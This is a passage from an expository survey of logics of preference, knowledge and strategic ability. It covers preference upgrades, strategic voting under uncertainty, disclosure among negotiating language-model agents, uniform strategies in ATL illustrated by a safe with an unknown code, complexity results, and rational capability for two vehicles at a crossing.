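Alex's preferences between fruits changed in the shop, although his ranking of worlds stayed the same, because each price he learned removed worlds from the comparison. As long as φ and ψ concern only facts about the outside world, learning can create a preference of the ▷ kind but never destroy one, because a ranking that holds among many worlds still holds among fewer. Learning can reverse a preference between statements about the agent's own knowledge. Naumov and Ovchinnikova imagine an agent who tosses a coin, fears that the world will end tomorrow, and compares the statements "I know it's heads exactly if the world ends" and "I know it's heads exactly if the world does not end". Before seeing the coin, the agent doesn't know that it's heads, so the first statement is true exactly if the world survives, and the agent prefers it. After a truthful announcement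 of heads, the first statement is true exactly if the world ends, so the agent prefers the second.

Being told what to do can also change an agent's ranking itself. Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu call such changes preference upgrades in *Dynamic Logic of Preference Upgrade* (2007). When someone suggests φ, the agent drops every link that puts a not-φ-world above a φ-world and keeps the rest of the ranking. Suppose someone suggests the travel guide to Pavel, who ranked the late guide at the bottom of the six worlds. He no longer ranks any scarf or novel above a late guide, but he doesn't rank the late guide above them either, so he still doesn't prefer the guide under the "every" rule.

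A command that the agent accepts requires a stronger change, which places every φ-world above every not-φ-world and keeps the old order within each group. After the command "guide", Pavel's ranking is guide on time, guide late, novel on time, scarf on time, novel late, scarf late, and he prefers the guide to the scarf under all three rules. Van Benthem and Liu show how to translate a statement about the agent's preferences after such a change into one about its preferences before, so a designer can check the effect of an instruction without building a new model. The order of commands matters, because if "scarf" follows "guide", both scarf worlds move to the top and the earlier command only decides between the guide and the novel. Each change represents an agent that adopts the new ranking. An agent that complies only because it fears a penalty keeps its old ranking of outcomes, so the modeller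 has to include the penalty in the worlds.

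## A vote among agents unsure of each other's preferences

Agents with different preferences can make a joint choice by voting. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, with a fixed order for breaking ties. A voter manipulates the election if she misreports her preferences and gets a winner she likes better than the one her sincere ballot would produce, while everyone else's ballot stays the same. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" only as a technical term, since one may doubt that voting this way is manipulative in the everyday sense. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every deterministic rule under which at least three candidates can win allows a manipulation in some election, unless one voter dictates the result.

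The theorem guarantees that a manipulation exists in some case, but a voter also has to find it. Chopra, Pacuit and Parikh, in *Knowledge-Theoretic Properties of Strategic Voting* (2004), note that a voter will not vote strategically unless she knows both that she should and which ballot to cast. Van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine, in *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge* (2013), build a fuller model of what voters know about each other.

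### Three voters and two worlds

A profile lists every voter's ranking of the candidates. A knowledge profile is a model of possible worlds, like the one for Sanaz and Pavel. Each world has a profile, and one world is the actual one. Two worlds can have the same profile and differ only in what the voters know.

Suppose three voters choose among a, b and c by plurality, and ties go to c first, then b, then a. Voter 1 ranks a above b above c, and voter 3 votes for c. Voter 2 votes for b in world w1 and for a in world w2.

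| Voter 1's ballot | Winner in w1 (voter 2 votes b) | Winner in w2 (voter 2 votes a) |
|---|---|---|
| a (sincere) | c | a |
| b | b | c |
| c | c | c |

In w1, a sincere ballot from voter 1 produces a three-way tie, which c wins. Voting for b instead gives b two votes, so it is a manipulation. In w2, her sincere ballot elects a, and voting for b would elect c. If voter 1 cannot tell the worlds apart, she has no insincere ballot that she knows would help her. If w1 is the actual world, she has a manipulation without knowing it.

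### Knowing that a manipulation exists and knowing which one

A voter can also know that she has a manipulation without knowing which ballot it is. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues say that she knows *de dicto* that she can manipulate if every world she considers possible contains some manipulation. She knows it *de re* if the same ballot is a manipulation in all of those worlds. Voter 1 above has neither kind of knowledge, because w2 contains no manipulation.

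Van Ditmarsch and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Borda rule, under which each voter ranks four candidates and gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Ties go to b, then c, then d, then a. Voter 1 ranks c, b, a, d. She is unsure of voter 3's ranking, so she considers two worlds possible. In one, the other two voters together give 2 points to a, 3 to b, 2 to c and 5 to d. In the other, they give 4 to a, 3 to b, 2 to c and 3 to d.

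| Voter 1's ballot | Winner in the first world | Winner in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| c, b, a, d (sincere) | b | b |
| c, a, b, d | c | a |
| c, d, b, a | d | c |

Each insincere ballot elects her favourite in one world and a candidate she likes less than b in the other. She knows that a manipulation exists, but she can't use this knowledge until she learns voter 3's ranking. A voter who knows that a manipulation exists can't lose that knowledge by learning something true, because true information only rules out worlds, and a manipulation exists in each world that remains.

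A weaker kind of manipulation is less durable, because it can stop being one when the voter learns more. It is a ballot that leads to a better winner in at least one world the voter considers possible and to a worse winner in none. Suppose that in the three-voter election voter 1 knows only that voter 2 will vote b or c. Voting b helps her if he votes b and makes no difference if he votes c, since c then wins anyway. If she learns that he votes c, voting b no longer gives her any advantage.

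### Equilibrium when voters are cautious

So far only voter 1 has acted strategically. If every voter may do so, the definition of equilibrium must account for what each voter knows. A conditional vote specifies one ballot for each set of worlds that a voter cannot tell apart, so it is a uniform strategy. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use no probabilities and assume that voters judge a ballot by the worst winner it could lead to. In a conditional equilibrium, each voter has a conditional vote, and no voter, in any state of knowledge, can improve her worst case by changing her ballot alone.

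To see what this adds, let voter 2 rank b, a, c in w1 and a, b, c in w2. He knows his own ranking, so he knows which world is actual. Voter 1 doesn't, and in this two-world model he knows that she doesn't. Assume that she votes sincerely unless she sees a reason not to. In w1, voter 2 then expects her to vote a. If he votes b, c wins, and if he votes a, a wins, which he prefers. He therefore votes a in both worlds, and this is an equilibrium. Voter 1 gets her favourite because she is uncertain and voter 2 knows it. (Both voting b in both worlds is an equilibrium too, so the definition alone doesn't settle the result.)

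We now add a third world, w1′, with the same rankings as w1, in which voter 1 knows voter 2's ranking and votes b. Voter 2 can't tell w1′ from w1. If he votes b, the winner is c in w1 and b in w1′. If he votes a, the winner is a in w1 and c in w1′. His worst case is c either way, so he sees no reason to abandon his favourite. Sincere voting by both voters in w1 is now part of an equilibrium, which it wasn't in the two-world model, and c wins although both rank it last. In w1, the rankings and the worlds voter 1 considers possible are the same in both models, which differ only in what voter 2 knows about her knowledge. *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?* (Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine, 2018) uses a different example to show that worlds with the same rankings can have different equilibria.

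### Who learns what

Suppose w1 is the actual world. Telling voter 1 that voter 2 ranks b first may or may not help, depending on what voter 2 knows about the disclosure.

| What the voters know | Voter 1 votes | Voter 2 votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 is unsure, and voter 2 doesn't know whether she is | a | b | c |
| Voter 1 is unsure, and voter 2 knows it | a | a | a |
| Voter 1 knows his ranking, and voter 2 expects her to adapt to it | b | b | b |
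| Voter 1 learns his ranking in private, and voter 2 still thinks she is unsure | b | a | c |

In the last row, each voter switches to help the other's candidate, and they elect the candidate they both rank last. "Voter 1 knows voter 2's ranking" is true in the last two rows, so a specification that requires only this does not distinguish success from failure. It also has to state whether voter 2 knows that voter 1 knows the ranking.

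Two voters who see the same published poll may still fail to coordinate. Suppose it reports one vote each for a, b and c. Voter 1 gains by switching to b if voter 2 stays put, and voter 2 gains by switching to a if voter 1 stays put, but if both switch, c still wins. Chopra and colleagues suggest treating opinion polls as the earlier stages of a longer election, which gives voters a reason to answer the polls strategically too.

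In some elections, truthful disclosure of preferences only helps. Bakhtiari and colleagues describe two children, Leela and Sunil, who choose between the films *Alice*, *Brave* and *Cars* by plurality. Ties go to *Brave* first, then *Alice*, then *Cars*. Sunil prefers *Cars* to *Brave* and *Brave* to *Alice*. He doesn't know whether Leela's order is the same as his or the reverse. If he votes for *Cars* and she votes for *Alice*, then *Alice*, his least favourite, wins the tie. So he votes for *Brave* to be safe, and it wins however she votes. If Leela shares his taste, she can tell him so, and both will vote for *Cars*.

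But suppose she actually prefers *Alice*. If she claims to prefer *Cars* and Sunil believes her, he votes for *Cars*, she votes for *Alice*, and *Alice* wins. If she had announced her real preference, he would have kept his vote for *Brave*. Sunil therefore shouldn't rely on her word unless something else ensures that she tells the truth. Both papers on knowledge profiles consider only truthful public announcements, and Bakhtiari and colleagues note that lies and private messages need a more complex analysis.

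Secrecy can protect a vote from manipulation. If it is common knowledge that each voter knows only her own ranking, no voter can know that she has a manipulation under plurality. For all she knows, everyone shares her ranking, and in that case her favourite already wins. *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) finds that proxies, who vote on behalf of followers, likewise can't tell whether a manipulation exists when they have no information about their followers' positions. With partial information, however, voting strategically can produce a worse result for the group than voting truthfully. But total secrecy would stop Leela and Sunil from agreeing on a film they both want.

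### Objections to the cautious voter

Voters who look only at the worst case ignore evidence that most people would use. Suppose voter 1's utilities for a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0. Switching her ballot from a to b raises her utility by 1 in w1 and lowers it by 2 in w2, so a voter who maximises expected utility switches if she thinks w1 is more than two-thirds likely. The cautious voter sees no reason to switch even if she is 99% sure of w1, because c could win whichever ballot she casts.

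*An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) lets a voter hold a range of probabilities and compares several decision rules. If a poll puts the probability of w1 between 60% and 90%, voter 1's expected gain from switching lies between −0.2 and 0.7. She should not switch under the paper's pessimistic rule, which uses the lower figure, but she should switch under a rule that averages the two figures, which gives 0.25. This model is more realistic, but someone has to supply the utilities and the range, and whether the voter switches depends on which rule she follows.

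An agent can also exploit another's caution without lying. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) describes a game in which player A moves left or right and then player B chooses the final outcome. Left gives A either 0 or 2, and right gives A either 1 or 3. A compares the worst cases and goes right, where B's own preference leads to 3 for A and 2 for B. But if B first commits truthfully to choosing the outcome worth 2 to A on the left, A's guarantee there rises to 2 and A goes left. B now gets 3 and A gets only 2, even though the disclosure raised A's guarantee. In a game with two options at every move and n moves per player, B needs at most n such disclosures to bring about any outcome this method can reach. With ten moves each, B needs at most ten disclosures, though the game has over a million possible endings. The method depends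 on A ignoring B's preferences. If A had expected B to pursue them, A would still have gone right.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that the voters also have common knowledge of the model's structure, including which worlds are possible and which ones each voter can't tell apart. This is a strong assumption for three voters and an even stronger one for a country. Myatt (2007), in *Theory of Strategic Voting*, argues that in earlier models of elections, equilibria with full coordination among voters depend critically on assumed common knowledge.

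### Disclosure between negotiating programs

The same conflict between coordination and exploitation arises when programs bargain, and Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Who Should Know What?* They had copies of ten language models trade with each other and varied only what each was told about the others' preferences. In one setting, two agents with different stocks of two resources negotiated an exchange. Under "coarse" disclosure, each agent saw which resource the other valued more, and under "full" disclosure it saw the exact values.

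In the exchange game, full disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. When given exact values, several models made more counteroffers that increased the proposer's gain but reduced the total. Full disclosure did more harm in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Coarse disclosure in these auctions revealed the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. Revealing exact figures instead cut Claude Opus 5.5's total gains from 94.6% to 64.1% and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%, as agents held out for better prices and missed profitable trades. Because full disclosure in the exchange game could raise or lower total gains depending on the model, a designer needs to know which agents will use a disclosure rule before choosing it.

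What an agent reveals in conversation matters as much as what the designer reveals. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested agents that negotiate for a person who has set a limit, such as the lowest acceptable refund. A simple rule-based agent that kept the limit secret secured on average 70% of the gain available above it. When Liu had the agent state the limit in one added sentence, it secured none. Seventeen open-weight language models revealed the limit in between 2% and 80% of their negotiations. The other side in these tests was a script that always exploited the disclosure, and Liu notes that current language models often fail to do so. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also found that language-model agents accurately understood the other side's preferences when told them, but did not reliably get better deals. In the terms of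 the Borda example, they knew what the other side wanted but not which offer to make. This weakness gives a designer no protection against a better negotiator.

For a sale, a designer could require that the seller's program know that some price suits both sides but never know the buyer's exact limit. The second condition must hold throughout the negotiation because the seller also learns from the buyer's offers. Even this requirement is too weak, since the seller could narrow the limit down to between 990 and 1,000 dollars without violating it. The designer also has to state how wide a range the seller must still consider possible.

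## A safe with an unknown code: when a team knows how to act

A safe opens with code 0 or code 1. Agent a may enter one digit, and a wrong digit locks the safe for good. The code is 0 in one possible starting world, s0, and 1 in the other, s1, and a cannot tell them apart. In plain ATL, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next "open" is true in both worlds, because a can open the safe by entering 0 at s0 and by entering 1 at s1, even though most people would say that a can only guess.

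Adding knowledge operators to ATL does not fix this. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) did so in *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, and called the result alternating-time temporal epistemic logic, or ATEL. The ATEL formula K_a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next "open" seems to mean that a knows it can open the safe. But the formula is true even though a lacks this ability, because ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next "open" holds in both of the worlds that a considers possible.

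The flaw is that ATEL allows a strategy that prescribes 0 at s0 and 1 at s1, although a cannot tell which state it is in. *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic* describes the problem as an agent having access to the current state of the whole system when it makes up its strategy. This matters if someone uses the logic to find plans, as van der Hoek and Wooldridge proposed for goals about what agents know in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*. The plan for the safe would be "enter 0 if the code is 0, and enter 1 if it is 1", which is correct, but a cannot follow it without knowing the code.

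### Four meanings of "can"

Several logicians set out to repair ATEL, among them Jamroga and van der Hoek in *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004). Most of the repairs allow only uniform strategies, so a has to enter the same digit at s0 as at s1. But uniformity alone doesn't settle the matter, because "always enter 0" is a uniform strategy, and at s0 it opens the safe. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish four meanings of "a can bring about φ", each stronger than the one before:

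1. Some assignment of actions to situations ensures φ, whether or not a could follow it.
2. Some uniform strategy ensures φ from the actual world.
3. Agent a knows that some uniform strategy ensures φ, but may not know which one.
4. There is a particular uniform strategy that a knows will ensure φ.

Agent a can open the safe in the first three senses, because in each world some uniform strategy works and a knows this. Agent a cannot open it in the fourth sense, because no single strategy works in both worlds. The difference between the third and fourth senses is the same as that between *de dicto* and *de re* knowledge that one can manipulate an election. Agent a is like the Borda voter who knew that some insincere ballot would help her but not which one.

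The first and second senses differ when the agent passes through several situations that look the same to it. Suppose another safe opens with the code 0, then 1. Agent a knows this, but it neither sees nor remembers whether it has already entered the first digit. Under a uniform strategy, it enters the same digit both times, and the safe stays shut. An agent that remembers its first entry can enter 0 and then 1. Pierre-Yves Schobbens therefore sorted versions of ATL by whether agents see the whole state and whether they remember the past, which gives four logics.

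A specification may need both the third and the fourth sense, for example to require that a thief know that the safe has a working code without knowing the code. Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes made this possible by evaluating formulas at a set of worlds instead of a single world. In their logic, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next "open" is true at a set if one uniform strategy opens the safe from every world in the set. It is true at {s0} and at {s1}, but false at {s0, s1}. The ordinary knowledge operator evaluates a formula at each world separately, so K_a ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ next "open" expresses the third sense. A second operator, for what they call constructive knowledge, evaluates the formula at all the worlds together and expresses the fourth.

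### A team member who sees the code

Another agent, b, sees the code but cannot reach the safe. At s0, b knows that the strategy "a enters 0" opens the safe, but a doesn't know this. Whether the team knows how to open the safe depends on how its members' knowledge is combined, and Jamroga and Penczek list several ways to combine it. Distributed knowledge pools what the members know, so it rules out every world that at least one member can rule out. It is stricter to require that each member know the strategy works, and stricter still to require that this be common knowledge.

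Without communication, the team passes only the weakest test. Agent b rules out s1, so the agents could identify "a enters 0" by pooling their knowledge, but a still has to guess. Now suppose that b can send one message containing the code. If the code is 0, the possibilities are as follows.

| Communication | Pooled knowledge identifies "a enters 0" | Each member knows it works | It is common knowledge that it works |
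|---|---|---|---|
| b cannot send anything | yes | no | no |
| The message arrives, but b cannot tell whether it did | yes | yes | no |
| The message arrives over a line that never fails | yes | yes | yes |

In the second row, a has the message and b can see the code, so both know that entering 0 opens the safe. But b doesn't know that a knows, as in the warehouse example, where notes could get lost.

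For this safe the second row is good enough, since only a has to act. Suppose instead that b must turn a handle at the moment a enters the digit, and that turning it with the wrong digit sets off an alarm. Both members know that the joint strategy "a enters 0 and b turns the handle" works. But b doesn't know that a knows this, so a cautious b leaves the handle alone. A formula that requires only that each member know a winning strategy counts this team as able to open the safe, because it assumes that both will carry out their parts. (It also assumes that both want the safe open.)

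Pooled knowledge is a useful requirement when the members can talk before they act, or when somebody else can collect what they know. In an example from Jamroga and Penczek, a company wants to start production but can't tell which of three phases the market is in: a bad market, a good time for small firms, or domination by a few large ones. One expert can recognise only the large-firm phase, and another only the bad market. In the small-firm phase, neither expert alone can name a strategy that is sure to succeed, but together they can, because the first rules out the large-firm phase and the second rules out the bad market. In a bad market, even their pooled knowledge isn't enough if the company has no memory and receives advice only once. If it starts production immediately, it makes a loss, and if it is told to wait, it will wait forever, since every phase looks the same to it. But the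 experts can help by telling it to wait and then advising it again in the next phase.

### Knowing what the others will do

The table is based on the assumption that a knows what b's message means. If the line never fails, at least two joint strategies are certain to work. In the first, b sends the code and a enters it. In the second, b sends the wrong digit and a enters the opposite of what it receives. If b follows the first and a follows the second, the safe locks, even though it was common knowledge that each strategy would have worked.

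Jamroga and Penczek mention a remedy for members who can confer in advance. They agree on a ranking of all their joint strategies, and each then follows the highest-ranked one that is commonly known to work. The remedy needs common knowledge because otherwise the members may disagree about which strategies qualify. Agents built by different companies may not have had a chance to confer.

Most logics of strategy and knowledge make one of two assumptions about what agents know of each other's strategies. Under the informed semantics, everyone's strategy is common knowledge. If agent b's strategy is to report the code and agent a hears "0" from b, a can conclude that the code is 0. Under the uninformed semantics, agents know nothing about each other's strategies. Agent a then learns nothing about the code from the same message, because for all a knows, b sends "0" whatever the code is.

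Many real cases lie in between. The company that built b may have published b's message format, and the company that built a may have read it, while b doesn't know whether it did. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) describes such cases with a set of sequences of agents, called an information perspective. If the sequence ab is in the set, a knows b's strategy. If bab is in it, b knows that a knows b's strategy, and so on for longer sequences. The set of all sequences of length two or more in which no agent appears twice in a row gives the informed semantics, and the empty set gives the uninformed one.

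If the set contains ab but not bab, agent a learns the code from the message, but agent b doesn't know that a has learned it. This makes no difference if a acts alone, but b can safely turn the handle only if the set also contains bab.

Sierra Miranda and Studer illustrate this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must play them in ascending order. The first player sees that the second holds a 1 and the third holds a 2. She could tell the second player about the 1, but then only that card would be played. Or she could tell the third player about the 2 and rely on the second to work out why. Suppose her strategy is to give this hint only when the second player has a 1, and otherwise to tell the second player that she has none. If the second player knows this strategy, she can infer from the hint that she holds a 1. She plays it and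 the third player plays the 2, so one hint leads to two correct moves. If the second player doesn't know the strategy, she learns nothing about her own hand from the hint. If she knows it but the first player doesn't know that she does, the first player cannot be sure that the hint will work.

Sierra Miranda and Studer also describe a task for which no finite number of levels is enough. Two agents have the input values 0 and 1, and each knows both values. They must settle on one value, and their choice must be common knowledge. One agent picks the smaller value and doesn't announce it. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the choice is common knowledge if and only if that agent's strategy is common knowledge. They conclude that solving the consensus problem requires common knowledge of strategies, but this depends on the choice being hidden. If both agents could see which value the first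 had picked, and it was common knowledge that they could, the choice would be common knowledge whatever they knew about strategies.

Their logic takes everyone's strategy as given and describes what the agents know as a result. It has no ability operator, so it can't yet express that a team is able to open the safe. In this logic, an agent that doesn't know another's strategy may consider it possible that it does know that strategy, and can therefore be unaware of its own ignorance. This can't happen when all strategies are common knowledge, or in the simpler models of knowledge used so far, where an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't.

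### What limited sight costs

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge presented ATEL as keeping ATL's fast model checking. ATEL could keep it because its strategies ignore what agents can see. For the safe, ATL's backward computation adds s0 because of move 0 and s1 because of move 1, without checking whether a can tell which move to make. Once strategies must be uniform, choosing an action at one state fixes the action at every state that looks the same to the agent, so a program can no longer build a strategy one state at a time.

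If agents have no memory, a checker can still use a method that always finishes. A memoryless uniform strategy lists one action for each situation the agent can distinguish, and a finite system has only finitely many such lists. The checker can try each list, delete the transitions it excludes, and test whether every remaining course of events meets the goal. Each test is quick, but the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can distinguish. The problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, so a program could solve it in polynomial time if it got instant answers to problems in the class NP, which ask whether a solution exists that passes a quick test.

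The difficulty comes partly from team members seeing different things. Jamroga and Penczek report that for goals one step ahead, like opening the safe, checking whether a team of one or two members knows how to succeed takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. With three members, the problem is as hard as any in NP. Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a game. For the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or y)", each world consists of one of the bracketed parts and one of the two entries in it.

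- The first member sees only which bracket it is and points to an entry.
- The second member sees only which variable the entry contains and declares that variable true or false.
- The third member sees nothing.

The team loses if the first member points to the world's own entry and the second member's declaration makes that entry false. Since the third member can't rule out any world, a winning joint strategy must work in every world. Here the first member can point to y in both brackets and the second can declare y true. For any formula of this shape, a winning strategy exists exactly if some choice of truth values makes the formula true. Finding such a choice is the standard example of a hard problem in NP.

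The problem is much harder for agents with perfect recall. Such an agent's strategy prescribes an action for every possible history, and there are infinitely many histories, so a checker can't try every strategy. For a single agent, the checker only has to track the set of states that the agent considers possible. A finite system has finitely many such sets, so the problem is decidable, though EXPTIME-complete. When two agents a and b observe different things, a's best action depends on what b will do, which depends on what b has seen and on what b expects of a. In general, no finite summary captures all of this.

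Jamroga and Penczek outline the proof that the problem is undecidable for teams. It takes an arbitrary Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and constructs a game in which two team members face an opponent. Each round of the game represents a stage of the machine's computation. The opponent adds new symbols to the tape when the machine needs them. The team members move the machine's reading head, with one handling the tape to its left and the other the tape to its right. The construction controls what each member can see so that uniform strategies have to simulate the machine correctly. The team can keep the game in states marked "ok" forever if and only if the machine never halts. A program that could always decide whether ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ always "ok" is true could therefore decide whether any given machine runs forever, and Alan Turing proved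 that no program can do this.

The problem becomes decidable if team members can communicate without restriction, since a team that shares everything its members see can act like a single agent. Sierra Miranda and Studer's logic is also decidable without its common-knowledge operator, even though its agents have perfect recall. Its only temporal operator is "next", so each formula concerns only a fixed number of future steps, and a formula with n nested knowledge operators depends only on sequences of at most n + 2 agents. It is an open question whether the full logic is decidable.

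Designers can also check whether a team has a memoryless strategy that meets the goal. If it does, the team can follow the same strategy when its members have memory. But a team with no such memoryless strategy may still have one that uses memory, as the two-digit safe shows.

Even with memoryless strategies, checking becomes harder when the input is a short description of the system instead of a list of its states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies systems described by yes-or-no variables and proves that checking ATL with uniform memoryless strategies is then Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete. The program now needs instant answers about solutions that may be exponentially long, because a strategy's list of actions can be exponentially longer than the system's description. The problem is probably harder than it is for agents that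 see the whole state, where it is EXPTIME-complete.

They show that, for goals one step ahead, checking whether some move by the team succeeds from the actual state is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a program needs only a moderate amount of memory but may need a lot of time. This is no harder than for agents who see everything, because only the move at the actual state matters. Checking whether one move succeeds from every state that some member considers possible is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete, even for these goals. For a large system described in this way, "a has a digit that opens the safe" is therefore probably much easier to check than "a knows which digit opens the safe".

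He and colleagues correct a 2015 result that put memoryless ATL in a lower complexity class, after finding errors in both halves of its proof. Their own proofs are new, and they acknowledge using the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to help with them, so independent checking would be valuable too. All these results concern the worst case, so a model checker may still handle a particular system quickly.

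## Two vehicles at a crossing: ability combined with preference

Two self-driving vehicles, A and B, reach a narrow crossing at the same moment. In every round, each chooses Move or Skip. A vehicle that moves alone gets across, but if both move while both are waiting, they crash. Each vehicle prefers crossing eventually to never crossing, and never crossing to crashing. Its preferences don't depend on how long it waits or whether the other vehicle gets across.

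Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, use a crossing like this one to combine ATL's ability operator with preferences. Five states are enough to model it. From the starting state, in which both vehicles are waiting, the moves lead to these next states:

| | B moves | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A moves | crash | only A has crossed |
| A skips | only B has crossed | both still waiting |

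When only one vehicle has crossed, the road is free, so the other gets across as soon as it moves. After a crash, the state no longer changes.

### What agents can do without dominated strategies

A concurrent game structure with preferences gives each agent, at each state, a ranking of all the courses of events that can follow. Agents rank whole courses because a single state doesn't show everything they care about. For example, the state "both still waiting" is harmless to a vehicle that crosses a round later but bad for one that waits forever.

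Li and colleagues assume only that a rational agent doesn't use a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another at a state if the agent strictly prefers its result whatever strategies the other agents follow, so a single tie between the two results rules out dominance.

The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ʳ φ means that coalition C can rationally ensure φ. It is true at a state if C has a joint strategy that ensures φ whatever the other agents do and in which no member's part is dominated. Adding this operator to ATL gives R-ATL. A smaller logic, R-CL, covers only what coalitions can ensure at the next step.

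In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this operator makes the distinction that ATL misses. The formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ʳ next "both cooperated" is false with the usual payoffs, because defecting dominates cooperating. It becomes true if the payoffs change so that cooperating is better for each agent whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues show that a vehicle at the crossing can rationally ensure that there is no crash at the next step, but cannot rationally ensure that it eventually crosses.

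For the result about avoiding a crash, A needs an undominated strategy that begins with Skip, and "always Skip" is one. A never crosses under it, and the only outcome A likes better is crossing. A strategy that dominates "always Skip" would therefore have to get A across whatever B does, and A has no such strategy. If A ever moves while B is waiting, B may move in the same round and they crash. If A never does, B may wait forever too, and then A never crosses.

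By the same argument, A cannot ensure that it eventually crosses. This result doesn't depend on A's preferences, so it also holds in plain ATL.

Preferences start to matter once B has crossed. A can then get across by moving, so "always Skip" is dominated. In plain ATL, A can still stay where it is forever, but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ʳ always "A has not crossed" is now false. The formula was true at the start because A had an undominated strategy of skipping even after B has crossed. A strategy has to be undominated only at the state where we evaluate the formula, so it can include actions that the agent will later have good reason not to take.

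### Why two rational vehicles can still crash

At the start, none of A's strategies is dominated, meaning that no strategy does strictly better than another against everything B might do. If a strategy has A move while B is waiting, B may move in the same round, and the resulting crash is the worst outcome. If a strategy never has A move while B is waiting, B may skip forever, and then A never crosses. Only a crash is worse than never crossing, and no other strategy can make A crash into a vehicle that never moves.

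Moving at once is therefore rational for both vehicles, and ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ʳ next "crash" is true. A designer cannot infer anything about what the vehicles will do in the first round from knowing that they are rational in this sense.

A stricter standard of rationality doesn't help much. Suppose we also exclude any strategy if another never does worse and sometimes does better. This excludes "always Skip", because A could instead skip until B has crossed and then move. But moving in the first round is not excluded, because it gets A across whenever B skips in that round. Any strategy for A that begins with Skip fails against some strategy for B that also begins with Skip, since B might later move at the same time as A, or never move. So both vehicles may still move in the first round and crash.

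Both vehicles can get what they want if one goes first and the other follows, so their goals are compatible. They only lack a way to settle the order, such as a right-of-way rule. Assuming that both vehicles are rational does not settle it.

### Preferences that don't change along the way

Each state has its own rankings, so an agent's preferences can change from one state to the next. For example, a vehicle might prefer to cross when it leaves the depot, but prefer to wait forever once it reaches an empty crossing. Whether crossing is the better plan then depends on which state's ranking is used.

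Li and colleagues call preferences stable when this doesn't happen. An agent with stable preferences ranks two futures at a later state in the same order as it ranked them earlier, as two continuations of the same course of events. Stability is a reasonable assumption for a program with a fixed goal, but less so for an agent whose owner may send new instructions during the journey, unless the modeller includes those instructions in the course of events.

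For stable preferences, Li and colleagues translate R-ATL into ordinary ATL. For each agent i, they add a basic fact, "agent i is rational", that tracks whether the agent's choices are rational. The translated formula requires the coalition to reach its goal while these facts stay true of its members, so it no longer refers to the rankings. Using this translation, they show that satisfiability for R-ATL with stable preferences is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for ATL. For R-CL it is PSPACE-complete. If these results are right, a designer can add preferences to an ATL specification without making satisfiability much harder to check in the worst case.

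However, the translation for R-ATL seems to have a gap. Suppose B has crossed and A wants only to cross eventually. Skipping is rational in every round because A can still move in the next one, but "always Skip" is dominated as a whole strategy. A translation that checks choices one at a time can't exclude it. The EXPTIME result may still be correct, but its proof would need to deal with such cases. The problem doesn't arise in R-CL, where each operator concerns a single step.

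### Reasoning about the other agent's rationality

In other games, knowing that the other agent is rational does help. Suppose agent A chooses Up or Down and agent B chooses Left or Right at the same time. Each cell gives A's utility first.

| | B chooses Left | B chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Up | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A chooses Down | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up is better for A whatever B does, so Down is dominated. B does better with Left if A chooses Up and with Right if A chooses Down, so neither of B's actions is dominated. If B knows A's preferences and knows that A is rational, B can conclude that A will choose Up, and then chooses Left. If B lacks either piece of knowledge, Right remains a reasonable choice.

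R-ATL doesn't capture this reasoning. Left gives B a utility of 2 if A is rational, but ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ʳ next "B gets at least 2" is false, because the operator restricts only the coalition's own strategies. Agents outside the coalition may still do anything, including choosing Down.

We can represent B's reasoning by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. In the first round, we eliminate Down. In the remaining game, B gets 2 from Left and 1 from Right, so we eliminate Right in the second round, leaving only Up and Left. Li and colleagues plan to extend their logic to this kind of repeated elimination.

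Johan van Benthem described repeated elimination as a series of public announcements that everyone is rational. The possible worlds are the four outcomes in the table, and each agent knows only its own action. An agent is rational at a world if it doesn't know of another action that would have been better. In the two worlds where A chooses Down, A knows that Up would have been better, so the first announcement rules out both. In the remaining world where B chooses Right, B now knows that A chose Up and that Left would have been better. Repeating the announcement rules out this world too.

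Repeating the announcement that "everyone is rational" is useful because the sentence's truth depends on what the agents know. At Up and Right, it was true until the first announcement made it false. Nobody has to make these announcements aloud, since each one represents a further step of reasoning that all the agents can carry out.

B doesn't need to be certain that A will choose Up in order to choose Left. If B thinks that A will choose Up with probability p, Left has an expected utility of 2p and Right has one of 3 − 2p, so Left is better when p is above three-quarters. This calculation treats the utilities as quantities and not just as a ranking, which Li and colleagues avoid doing.

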